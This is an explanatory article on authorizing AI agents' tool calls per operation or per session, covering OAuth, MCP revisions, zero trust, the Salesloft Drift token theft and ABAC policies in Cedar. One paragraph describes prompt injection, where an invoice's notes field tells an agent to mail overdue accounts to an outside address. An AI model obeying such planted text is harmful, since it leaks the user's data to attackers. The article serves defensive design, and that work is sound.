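# Per-operation and per-session authorization for AI agents that access data

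## Authentication, authorization and the requests an agent makes

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions, such as looking up records, querying databases or sending messages, and then carries them out on other systems. When those systems hold an organisation's data, the organisation has to decide what the agent may access. It can decide once, when the agent starts work, and rely on that decision until the approval expires, or it can decide separately for each action the agent attempts. Both approaches are older than AI agents, and most of the vocabulary comes from web logins and the shared computers of the 1970s.

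### What a login leaves undecided

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether that party may do a particular thing. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends that developers keep the two separate, because a person who has logged in correctly is often not allowed to do everything the system can do.

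When a finance analyst signs in to her company's invoicing site, she types a password and the server checks it, which completes authentication. So that she doesn't have to repeat this on every page, the server starts a session, a period after login during which a system keeps treating the caller as already approved. In a browser, a session usually relies on a cookie. The server generates a random secret, which the browser stores and sends back with each later request. The server recognises the secret and skips the password. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards institute's guidelines on digital identity, describes sessions as preferable to constantly re-entering credentials, because people get tired of typing them and find workarounds.

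The cookie ties each request to the browser that logged in. The server must separately check whether the analyst may see the particular record she asks for, and programmers forget this check often enough that OWASP put the mistake first in its 2023 list of API security risks. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a caller with a valid login who changes "shop1" to "shop2" in the address of a financial record. The server returns the second shop's figures without checking whether the caller may read them.

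A person who wants another program to act for her could give it her password, but then it could do everything she can. OAuth, the usual standard for this, avoids that problem. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes how the program instead gets an access token, a credential sent with a request that shows what its holder may do and until when. An authorization server issues the token, after asking the person for consent if necessary. The token has named permissions called scopes, such as one for reading files and another for writing them. A token can outlast the visit that produced it, and NIST warns services not to assume from the token that the person is still there.

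### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. To let it act, an application gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that software outside the model carries out. The application adds the result to the model's input, and the model either writes another call or gives its answer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications reach tools and data, defines the format of these messages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as an example. The model picks the "get_weather" tool and supplies "New York" as the location. The application sends the call to a server, receives a reply of 72°F and partly cloudy, and passes it to the model. The specification calls such tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and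 invoke them without a person choosing each one.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for a gateway that checks agents' requests at the tool call, because that is where text becomes action. The gateway decides before the call has any effect, and it returns a refusal as a protocol error so that the agent's software cannot mistake it for a result. The model's choice of tool does not count as permission. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, the model proposes an action, and the system must still authenticate the parties, decide whether to allow the action, enforce the decision and record it.

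### Dana's forty calls

This invented example uses specific numbers to make comparisons concrete. Dana, a finance analyst, asks an assistant to summarise the northern region's overdue invoices. The assistant makes 40 tool calls in 12 minutes, one every 18 seconds. With each call it sends an access token valid for 60 minutes, with one scope for reading invoices and another for sending mail. If the authorization server issued the token when the work began, the token has 48 minutes left when the assistant finishes the summary.

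The first call might list the overdue accounts and their invoice numbers, which the assistant then uses as arguments in later calls. A credit note on one invoice might lead the assistant to look up an older invoice.

Counting tool calls is also coarse, because one call may contain several operations. An operation is one attempt to read, change or send a particular piece of data. If the assistant fetches ten invoices at once, it makes one call and attempts ten operations.

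### How often to decide

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "authorize" as granting a principal (an entity that can hold permissions) access to certain information, which an administrator does ahead of time. OWASP uses a NIST definition in which authorization means verifying that a requested action is approved, which happens after the request arrives. Real systems do some of both, but they differ in how much the later check adds to the earlier grant.

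Per-session authorization means deciding once what a caller may do and relying on that decision until the session or token ends. Per-operation authorization means deciding whether to allow each operation separately, based on its details and current facts. There are usable options between these two extremes.

| One decision per | What the decision covers | Decisions in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Whatever Dana's account may do until she logs out | 1 |
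| Token | Anything within the two scopes, for 60 minutes | 1 |
| Task | The summary of northern overdue invoices | 1 |
| Tool call | One call, with its arguments | 40 |
| Data item | One invoice or one message | 400, if each call touches ten items |

Authorizing by login, by token or by task takes a single decision in this example, but each allows very different things. An approval for the task could limit the assistant to reading northern invoices, which the token as issued does not do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes roughly this. Its system derives a statement of intent from the user's request, uses it to narrow the existing permissions, and hides the tools that the task does not need. It also checks each proposed call, so it works at two levels of the scale.

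Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, complains that agents today "have passwords but no permission slips", and proposes software that checks every tool call against a written policy before it runs. This check applies to the call as a whole rather than to each data item it returns. If a call fetches ten invoices and two of them belong to the southern region, approving the call releases all ten unless something nearer the data filters them.

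### A token on every request

Under MCP, the client must send its access token in the "Authorization" header of every HTTP request, which can look like per-operation authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the server to validate the token each time and confirm that it was meant for that server. The server returns a 401 error if the token is expired or invalid, and a 403 if it lacks the necessary scope.

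The assistant presents its token 40 times, and the server checks it each time. Each check shows that the request comes from the holder of a valid token, which authenticates the request. An older IETF draft of OAuth used the more accurate verb: the client "authenticates by presenting the access token".

The scope comparison is a decision about permission, but a limited one, because the server only checks the kind of request against a list set when the token was issued. A call for a northern invoice and a stray call for a southern one both count as reading invoices, so the server gives them the same answer. Repeating the comparison 40 times adds no new facts about the invoice, the purpose or Dana. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a valid token shows that a request comes from known software, but not whether the operation fits the current task, recipient or class of data.

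An MCP server may also determine the scopes it requires from the arguments and context of a particular request. When a server gives the model an identifier to pass back later, such as a shopping basket number, the Model Context Protocol page on tools advises the server to check the caller's authorization against that identifier on every call, but a server can conform to the protocol without following this guidance. The July 2026 revision removes sessions from the protocol itself, but that does not settle whether servers check authorization on every call. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents the change mainly as a way to make servers easier to scale.

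### Complete mediation and least privilege

Much of the case for per-operation authorization goes back to a sentence in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They called this principle complete mediation. It leaves some room for a system to remember the result of an earlier check, as a session does, but designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed that way and should systematically update remembered results whenever someone's authority changes.

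Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that such changes can be awkward. An owner may withdraw a user's access to a file while the user has it open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. The same dilemma arises if an owner withdraws access while Dana's assistant is at call 20.

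"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

A system can satisfy least privilege or complete mediation without satisfying the other. Dana's token violates least privilege before the assistant makes any calls, because it allows access to mail and her request, as worded, doesn't involve mail. An administrator could drop the mail scope, restrict reading to the northern region and cut the lifetime to 15 minutes. This would make the grant much smaller, but a single decision would still authorize every operation. Conversely, a system that checked all 400 operations against a rule letting finance staff read every invoice in the company would satisfy complete mediation but stop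 very little.

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into several levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent inherits. Ordinary scopes help somewhat with the first level, because an MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. They help much less with the others.

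### Why agents strain session approval

Session approval has worked tolerably on the web for decades, but with an agent, no person chooses each request and there is no fixed program to inspect. In a web session, the server approves Dana once, but Dana still picks every page. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes button clicks and form submissions as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent has to interpret looser instructions, such as a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice with a voice command. Scheduled jobs also have no person behind each request, but Surapani and colleagues note that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources known in advance. An administrator can read that program and see what it will request.

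Nobody knows the sequence of calls at the time of approval. Neither Dana nor the person who configured her assistant could have listed the 40 calls beforehand, because the second depended on what the first returned. Whoever grants the permissions has to guess which ones the task will need, and will tend to guess broadly so that the task doesn't fail. The permissions may also have to cover several organisations, since authorization relationships in an MCP deployment can cross organisational boundaries (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). South states that approving a flexible agent in advance is at odds with least privilege.

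The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. But if Dana had to approve every call, she would face a prompt every 18 seconds for 12 minutes, all for a summary she requested so that she wouldn't have to go through the invoices herself. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. At this pace, software has to authorize each operation by applying rules that people wrote earlier, and ask for human confirmation only at the few steps where a mistake would be serious.

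The material an agent reads can also influence its next call. Suppose the notes field of a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to mail the full list of overdue accounts to an outside address. A clerk would probably find this strange, but a model may follow it as if it came from Dana and write a call to the mail tool. This is called prompt injection. The token is valid and carries the mail scope, so the server's token checks pass. The call is wrong because of its recipient and contents, and because Dana never asked for it, but the token's scopes record none of that.

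Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself. Their argument assumes only that models are unreliable, not that they are malicious. The system can check at the time of the mail call whether Dana's request justifies it, but this is hard to determine. "Summarise the overdue invoices" does not name the permitted recipients, and Surapani and colleagues concede that software that derives limits from such a sentence can misread it or accept a broader reading that an attacker has suggested.

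## How session authorization works and what it leaves open

Dana's request doesn't involve mail, but her assistant's token lets it send mail. OAuth tokens tend to allow more than the task needs because a person approves a list of permissions once, before the work starts, and servers rely on that list until the token expires.

### The grant, step by step

Suppose the company runs one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with tools for invoices and mail. The assistant's first request has no token, so the server returns a 401 error and directs it to the authorization server that can issue one. Some agents never go through the steps below, because authorization is optional in MCP and programs that connect to a server over a local pipe should take credentials from their environment instead.

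The assistant's software chooses which scopes to request and opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. She logs in and sees a consent page listing permissions to read invoices and send mail. She decides whether this application may have these permissions on this server, but nobody asks her later whether each permission suited the task.

If she agrees, the authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for the access token. A precaution called PKCE ties this exchange to the program that began it. The assistant generates a secret at the start, sends only a value derived from it, and must then produce the secret to redeem the code. The authorization server sets the token's lifetime and may grant fewer scopes than the assistant requested. The assistant also has to name the server where it will use the token, and other servers must reject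 it. If Dana's job or region should affect what the token allows, the authorization server has to consider it when it issues the token.

The company's server repeats its token checks on each of the 40 calls, but none of the checks depends on Dana's current position. If she moves to another department at minute 3, the token is still the same at minute 4. A server can look up information that isn't in the token, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes "without server-side authorization logic" as a common mistake.

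The access token expires after 60 minutes, regardless of when the assistant finishes the summary, and the server then answers with a 401 again. The authorization server can choose to issue the assistant a refresh token, a second credential that the assistant can exchange for a new access token without involving Dana. For programs that can't keep a long-term secret, such as desktop applications, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. The authorization server can also check Dana's current permissions during the exchange, but whether it does depends on how the organisation has set it up. If it only confirms that the refresh token is genuine, the assistant can still use Dana's consent from Monday to get working access tokens on Friday.

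### Why scopes cover everything the task might need

If call *i* needs the set of scopes *S*ᵢ, a single token for all 40 calls in Dana's task must contain *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*₄₀. Each call then runs with the whole union, including scopes that only other calls need. Nobody can list the calls in advance, and the scopes have to suit other users besides Dana. Some of those users ask for their summaries by email, so a developer who wants the assistant to work for everyone will request the mail scope for everyone.

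MCP's defaults can have a similar effect. A server may name the scopes it needs when it first refuses a request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol explains that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a server's field to choose among scopes, so the authorization server and the user are left to narrow the list at the consent stage. The advertised list is supposed to contain only the scopes that basic functions require, so the harm depends on how closely the server's operator has followed that rule.

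The protocol also lets an assistant start with few permissions and request more later. Suppose Dana's token covers only invoices and the assistant tries to send a message. The server should return a 403 error marked "insufficient_scope" and name the missing scope. The assistant goes back to the authorization server, Dana approves the addition, and the assistant retries the call with a new token. This is called step-up authorization. It's the part of the flow closest to per-operation authorization, because someone approves or denies the permission at the moment an operation needs it.

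The new permission still lasts for the session. Dana may have had one message in mind, but the new token lets the assistant send any number of messages to anyone until it expires. The client is also supposed to request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so that it keeps invoice access when it gains mail access. The flow has no step for giving a scope back. Servers can widen the token further, since Model Context Protocol recommends that they ask for related scopes that "commonly work together" along with the one the current operation requires. Dana sees fewer prompts as a result, but the assistant gets permissions that no operation has needed yet.

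Step-up has also been unreliable in practice. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported having to log out completely and consent again because the editor offered no way to add a scope during a session. WunderGraph, a software company, tried to give each tool its own scope. Its *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test with the example client from MCP's official TypeScript toolkit and concludes that step-up isn't yet a solved problem. Two reports don't show how common these problems are, but a developer who runs into either one can easily avoid it by requesting every scope at the start.

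### How long Dana's token stays open

Dana's token stays valid for 48 minutes after her task ends, which is 80% of the token's lifetime. During that time, any program that obtains it can read any invoice the scope covers and send mail.

Suppose Dana's manager withdraws her access to the northern region at minute 5. If the server relies on the token alone, the token stays valid for 55 more minutes. The assistant has made 17 calls by then, including the one at minute zero, and the server will answer the remaining 23. At ten invoices per call, that is 230 operations on data Dana is no longer allowed to see.

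More generally, a token with lifetime *L* stays valid for *L* − *t* after a change at time *t*. If the change is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life, the average remaining validity is half the lifetime, which is 30 minutes here.

Shortening the token's lifetime helps only if the token expires before the task ends. A 15-minute token would remain valid for 10 minutes after the withdrawal, and the task ends at minute 12, so all 23 calls would still succeed. A six-minute token would remain valid for one more minute, long enough for three calls, and then the assistant would need a new one.

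Dana has lost access to the northern region but may still read invoices from the others, so the authorization server has no reason to refuse her another token with the invoice scope, and she might use it to read northern invoices just as she could with the old one. Even if revocation of the old token reaches the server instantly, it interrupts her legitimate work on the other regions, and the replacement has the same scope. The authorization decision has to take the region into account, either through a narrower scope or through a lookup when the server handles each call.

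### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, which customers had connected to those accounts. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the campaign from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

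The attackers first ran queries that counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then exported records in bulk, requesting up to 10,000 cases in one query, and searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known activity, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were valid, and requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server.

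Eight days after the revocation, Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. An agent provider that connects to many services holds tokens from many separate consents, and a thief who breaks into its systems can steal them without tricking any of the people who consented.

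The thieves took refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would not reliably have locked them out. Checking each query separately would not have stopped the export of 10,000 cases if the rule simply allowed Drift to read support cases. To stop it, the rule would have had to depend on something that set the attackers apart from Drift, such as the number of records or the origin of the requests. Many of the addresses that Google published were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

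### MCP sessions, their removal and handles

Until 2026, MCP had its own sessions, which are easy to confuse with the session in per-session authorization. In revision 2025-11-25, a client began with a handshake, and if the server replied with a session identifier, the client had to repeat it on every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports MCP's development, notes that the handshake was mandatory but the identifier was the server's choice.

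The identifier let a server keep track of things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, but was not meant to prove who was calling. The security guidance for that revision required servers with authorization to verify every inbound request and said they "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication". If a server ignored this, anyone who obtained or guessed an identifier could act as its owner. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that led to the removal of sessions, reports a related fault in MCP's official Python toolkit. The toolkit's session manager routed requests by identifier without checking that the caller had created the session, so any other authenticated user with a leaked identifier could take over the session.

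MCP sessions also had no agreed length. According to Alexander, ChatGPT created a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications created one at launch, and web clients typically created one per page load. If a server had tied Dana's approval to her MCP session, the approval could have lasted for one call or for as long as she left the application open. Few servers depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% never referred to the session identifier in their application code, and only 0.5% tied login or token data to it.

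Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake, the session identifier and the protocol-level session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*). In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a search for otters used to require a handshake and then a call tied to one copy of the server, but now takes a single request that any copy can answer.

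This change did not create per-operation authorization, since Dana's token has the same two scopes and 60-minute lifetime under either revision. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, by Descope, a company that sells login software, also says the biggest change is in how MCP communicates. The revision did remove a convenient label for grouping log entries.

Servers that need to remember something between calls now use explicit handles, identifiers that a model passes back as ordinary arguments. In Dana's case, one tool might search for overdue northern invoices, store the results and return the handle "qry_7f3a". The assistant would send "qry_7f3a" with each later call to fetch ten invoices at a time.

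Since the handle is ordinary text in the conversation, it can end up in chat logs, copied messages or instructions to another agent. The Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing the data under both the handle and the user's identity, taken from the verified token, so a colleague who sends the user's handle "qry_7f3a" gets no data. Alexander compares this to a Google Docs link, which identifies a document while a separate access list determines who may open it. If a server has no authentication, the handle is the only protection, so he recommends giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

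The server must check who owns the handle, but that check doesn't establish whether the owner may still see the data it refers to. By minute 6, Dana has lost access to the northern region, but "qry_7f3a" is still her search, so the ownership check passes. If the server checked her region only when it ran the search, the handle now works like a small session, letting the assistant keep reading invoices she may no longer see. To prevent this, the server has to check her access to the underlying invoices each time the assistant uses the handle.

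### Enterprise-managed authorization

The consent page lets Dana decide what the assistant may reach, but her employer may not want that decision to be hers. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves the decision to the organisation's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in. The security team sets the policy there, and employees no longer have to authorize each server themselves.

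Dana signs in as usual in the morning. When the assistant needs the company's server, the identity provider signs a short-lived statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server" (Model Context Protocol, *Identity assertion*). The assistant then exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token at another authorization server, as IETF's *ID Token Authz Grant* (2025) describes.

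This helps a company keep unapproved assistants away from its data and stop issuing new grants to someone who has left. The identity provider still decides on one grant per server, so if Dana's assistant uses three servers, the provider makes three decisions, whether the assistant then sends 40 calls or 4,000. The signed statement doesn't distinguish northern invoices from southern ones. If an administrator removes Dana from the server's approved users at minute 5, the identity provider can refuse to issue the next statement, but the access token the assistant already has keeps working until it expires, unless something else stops it first.

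### Authentication on deployed MCP servers

A grant can only protect a server that requires a token, and many MCP servers don't. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is by a team led from Fudan University in China. The team found 28,715 possible servers using two search engines that index internet-connected systems, then sent each one an MCP handshake and confirmed 7,973 as live.

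| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a customer database that its owner had meant for internal use, and anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The search engines may miss servers on private networks or behind firewalls, where a company would probably keep Dana's invoices.

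The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and confirmed 325 flaws by hand, with at least one on every server. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a new client application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, persuade a user to approve the request, and receive the resulting one-time code. Eighty-one servers accepted requests with PKCE missing or weakened, which makes an intercepted code easier to exchange for a token.

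To test servers efficiently, Zhou and colleagues chose ones that let clients register automatically. Of the 2,428 servers, 1,118 advertised this feature, but 316 of those had to be dropped because of strict enterprise access controls. Registration flaws are therefore bound to be more common in this sample than among OAuth servers in general, and the sample leaves out the kind of server that a careful company would run. The results don't show that every OAuth-protected MCP server is flawed. The July 2026 revision has since deprecated this form of automatic registration, although it remains available for compatibility.

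These flaws affect the grant itself, so checking every operation wouldn't fix them. If an attacker obtains a token in Dana's name, later checks will apply Dana's permissions to his requests and allow anything she could do. Zhou and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues on failures that occur after the grant. Huang's team found that MCP servers commonly reuse a cached authorization across tool calls, regardless of who is calling.

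### What NIST means by "per-session"

NIST's main document on how often to authorize seems to support both per-operation and per-session authorization. *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes zero trust, an approach to security in which a user or device isn't trusted just for being on the company's network. Its definition of zero trust refers to "least privilege per-request access decisions", but the third of its seven tenets grants access to individual resources "on a per-session basis".

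The third tenet was meant to replace the practice of letting users who logged in to the internal network reach a broad collection of systems. Rose and colleagues want an organisation to evaluate the requester before granting access to a resource, and approval for one resource doesn't carry over to another. But they require only that the evaluation happened "sometime recently", not necessarily right before the transaction, so the tenet on its own doesn't require a new decision for every operation.

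The sixth tenet also calls for continual monitoring, with possible reauthorization while the user is working. An organisation's policy sets the triggers for reauthorization, such as elapsed time, a request for a new resource, an attempt to modify something or unusual activity. Rose and colleagues also warn against assuming that all requests after a login are equally valid. In a draft of the accompanying practice guide, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), the system likewise evaluates a request, creates a secure session if policy allows it, and then keeps assessing the risk to decide whether access should continue.

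For Dana, the number of decisions depends on what counts as a resource. If the whole invoicing system is one resource, a single decision at minute zero satisfies the third tenet for all 400 operations, but if each invoice is a resource, the assistant needs a new decision for each one it opens. Rose and colleagues count "all data sources and computing services" as resources, which seems to fit better with treating the whole system as one. A vendor can therefore follow the third tenet and still make only one decision for the whole task, so a buyer should ask what triggers a new decision.

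### When a session is enough

Session authorization is simple to build and explain because the policy is a short list of scopes and the decision happens in one place. It can be fast, since a server can check a signed token without querying another system about Dana on every call. It also prompts people less often. Model Context Protocol warns that badly chosen scopes can lead to frequent interruptions, and Rose and colleagues expect reauthorization policies to balance security against availability, usability and cost.

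Stopping a task halfway is also risky. If the server refuses the last ten of Dana's calls, she may get a summary that omits a quarter of the data, and she could act on it without noticing the omission.

A session is often adequate for a short, narrow, read-only task. Suppose Dana's assistant had a 15-minute token that could only read northern invoices. If her manager withdrew her access at minute 5, the assistant would still make 23 calls, but it would only read invoices that she could have opened herself five minutes earlier. Many companies would accept this for a routine change of duties, but probably not if they had withdrawn her access because they suspected her of leaking data. A malicious instruction hidden in an invoice would also be less dangerous, because the assistant couldn't use this token to send mail.

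The argument weakens quickly when any of these conditions changes. If the assistant sends a message or makes a payment after Dana has lost the authority for it, letting the token expire won't undo the action. Longer tasks also leave more time for the original decision to become wrong. The Agentic AI Foundation expects agents' work to run for extended periods, span several systems and require additional privileges. An assistant that spends a month chasing overdue invoices could get Dana's consent once and keep refreshing its token after she has moved to another job.

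## How an attribute-based decision is made for one request

Scopes can't distinguish a northern invoice from a southern one, but attribute-based access control (ABAC) can, because it applies rules to facts about the invoice. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object by applying policies to attributes of the subject and object and to environment conditions. The subject is the person or program making the request, and the object is whatever the system protects. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "region = north". Environment conditions, such as the time or the current threat level, belong to neither the subject nor the object.

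The definition comes down to one formula:

permit if and only if *f*(*s*, *o*, *a*, *e*) = true

Here the policy is the function *f*, *s* stands for the subject's attributes, *o* for the object's, *a* for the requested action's and *e* for the environment's. For Dana's assistant, a sensible *f* would return true when the action is reading, the invoice belongs to the region in her task, Dana is allowed to see that region, and the task is still open. The task's region and status go in *e* because they aren't properties of Dana or the invoice.

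This *f* doesn't mention Dana or any particular invoice. If the company hires another analyst, the rule covers her without an edit once the personnel department records her team and regions. Hu and colleagues count this among the main benefits of ABAC, because whoever protects the data doesn't have to know in advance who will ask for it.

### The path of one request

Suppose the assistant requests invoice 1041, from the northern region, at minute 3. XACML, a policy language and architecture from the standards body OASIS, defines 14 steps for handling such a request, and Hu and colleagues describe largely the same components.

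The finance team's rule starts as an English sentence, which may well be ambiguous. Before any request arrives, an administrator has to turn it into rules that software can evaluate, then test and store those rules.

The assistant's call reaches an enforcement point, which holds it until an authorization decision arrives. The enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the invoicing server or code inside it. Different kinds of enforcement points, such as web servers and email programs, use different request formats, so a component called the context handler translates the call into a standard form. Without it, a company would have to rewrite the same policy for each kind of enforcement point.

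The decision point receives the translated request and finds the policies that apply. So far it has little more than Dana's identity, the action and the number 1041, but the rule also depends on Dana's regions, the invoice's region and the task's status. The context handler gets these from policy information points, the systems that hold the facts, which here are the personnel directory, the invoicing database and the assistant application's list of tasks. The context handler can also fetch attributes early or reuse stored copies, but they may have changed by the time the decision is made.

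The decision point then evaluates the policy and returns a decision. The context handler translates the decision back, and the enforcement point passes the call on or refuses it. Product documentation usually abbreviates the decision point to PDP and the enforcement point to PEP.

A permit can come with an obligation, an action that the enforcement point must perform when it carries out the decision. Legg and Dangerville's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that generalises XACML, gives the example of a physician who may write to a patient's record provided that the system emails the patient. For Dana, the obligation might be to remove bank details from an invoice before releasing it. OASIS requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it understands every obligation and can carry it out, so a gateway that can't redact must refuse to release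 the invoice. The decision point can also return advice, which the enforcement point may ignore. XACML doesn't define any standard obligations, so policy authors and enforcement point developers have to agree on what "redact" means.

### Default deny and conflicting rules

Rules often fail to cover a request. In another of Legg and Dangerville's examples, a company called Medi Corp has one rule, which permits anyone with a company email address to do anything. Bart Simpson, whose email address is at another domain, asks to read his own medical record. The rule's condition is false, and no rule forbids the request, so the decision point returns "NotApplicable". It can also return "Permit", "Deny" or "Indeterminate", which means that an error interrupted the evaluation. A "deny-biased" enforcement point treats NotApplicable as a refusal, so Bart doesn't get his record, though he might if the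 enforcement point were configured differently.

With Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, the decision point returns only "allow" or "deny". It applies the default itself, denying every request that no policy specifically permits.

Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the legal department forbids anyone to open invoices that are part of a lawsuit, and invoice 1041 is one of them. Dana's rule permits the request and the legal department's rule denies it. In XACML, the policy author chooses a combining algorithm to resolve the conflict. Under "deny-overrides" the request is denied, under "permit-overrides" it is permitted, and under "first-applicable" the result depends on which rule comes first in the list. When several departments write policies, the organisation also needs a policy for deciding whose take priority, which Hu and colleagues call a metapolicy.

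Policy authors can't change how Cedar resolves conflicts between policies. One satisfied "forbid" policy overrides any number of "permit" policies, whatever their order. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision engine has these properties and denies by default. A reviewer therefore only has to check that at least one permit applies and no forbid does. The drawback is that a permit can't make an exception to a forbid. If a forbid covers disputed invoices and one lawyer has to open them, the policy author must write her exception into the forbid itself.

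### Five requests under one policy

In plain words, the policy for Dana's task could be: "A member of the finance team may read an invoice if her task is still open, the invoice carries the task's region, and she may see that region herself. Only the payments team may read bank details." In Cedar, it looks like this:

```
permit (
    principal in Team::"finance",
    action == Action::"readInvoice",
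    resource is Invoice
)
when {
    context.task.open &&
    resource has region &&
    resource.region == context.task.region &&
    principal.regions.contains(resource.region)
};

permit (
    principal in Team::"payments",
    action == Action::"readBankDetails",
    resource is Invoice
);
```

Cedar's "principal" is the subject, "resource" is the object and "context" is the environment. The test "resource has region" checks that the invoice has a region label. The policy doesn't require the invoice to be overdue, because a credit note may lead the assistant to an older invoice that the customer has already paid. The policy treats each request as Dana's, but a full system would also check what the assistant itself may do.

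Cedar does not support obligations. According to the documentation for one of its toolkits, Cedar returns only "Allow" or "Deny", and notes attached to a policy do not affect the result. If an invoice contains bank details, the enforcement point therefore makes one request to read the invoice and another to read the bank details. If Cedar allows the first and denies the second, the enforcement point removes the bank details from the invoice.

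The application opens a task record when Dana makes her request and closes it at minute 12, when the summary is finished. Her token is valid until minute 60.

| Request | Token check | Policy decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern invoice, minute 3 | Pass | Permit | All conditions hold |
| Southern invoice, minute 4 | Pass | Deny | The task covers only the north |
| Northern invoice with bank details, minute 5 | Pass | Permit, with the field removed | Dana isn't on the payments team |
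| Northern invoice, minute 30 | Pass | Deny | The task closed 18 minutes earlier |
| Invoice with no region label, minute 6 | Pass | Deny | The label test fails |

All five requests pass the token check because the token is valid and has the scope for reading invoices. Dana could open the southern invoice herself on the company's invoicing site. The policy stops the assistant from doing so because she didn't ask it to.

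The policy that denied the minute-30 request also limits what a thief can do with Dana's token, which stays valid for 48 minutes after the task ends at minute 12. During that time, the policy denies all the thief's requests unless he can also open a new task in Dana's name. While the task is open, a thief or a misbehaving assistant could read every northern invoice, because the policy doesn't take earlier requests into account.

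AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same order of evaluation for AgentCore.

### Roles, relationships and capabilities

Many companies control access by role. An administrator gives permissions to a role such as "finance analyst" and then assigns people to it. Hu and colleagues treat this as a special case of ABAC that uses a single attribute. Roles are easy to explain, and a manager can review a list of who has which. They work badly when a decision depends on several facts. If the company has eight regions and only some people in each may see bank details, it needs 16 roles. Access that ends when Dana's task does would require a new role for every task. Hu and colleagues call the resulting mass of narrow roles with few members "role explosion".

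Google's Zanzibar, which manages permissions for services including Drive and YouTube, stores relationships instead of attributes. OpenFGA is an open-source system of the same kind. For Dana's task, such a system might store one link that lets task 77 read the northern region and another that places invoice 1041 in that region. The decision point permits a request if it can follow links from the requester to the object. This approach suits documents that people share through folders and teams. Times, amounts and threat levels fit less naturally because they aren't links between things.

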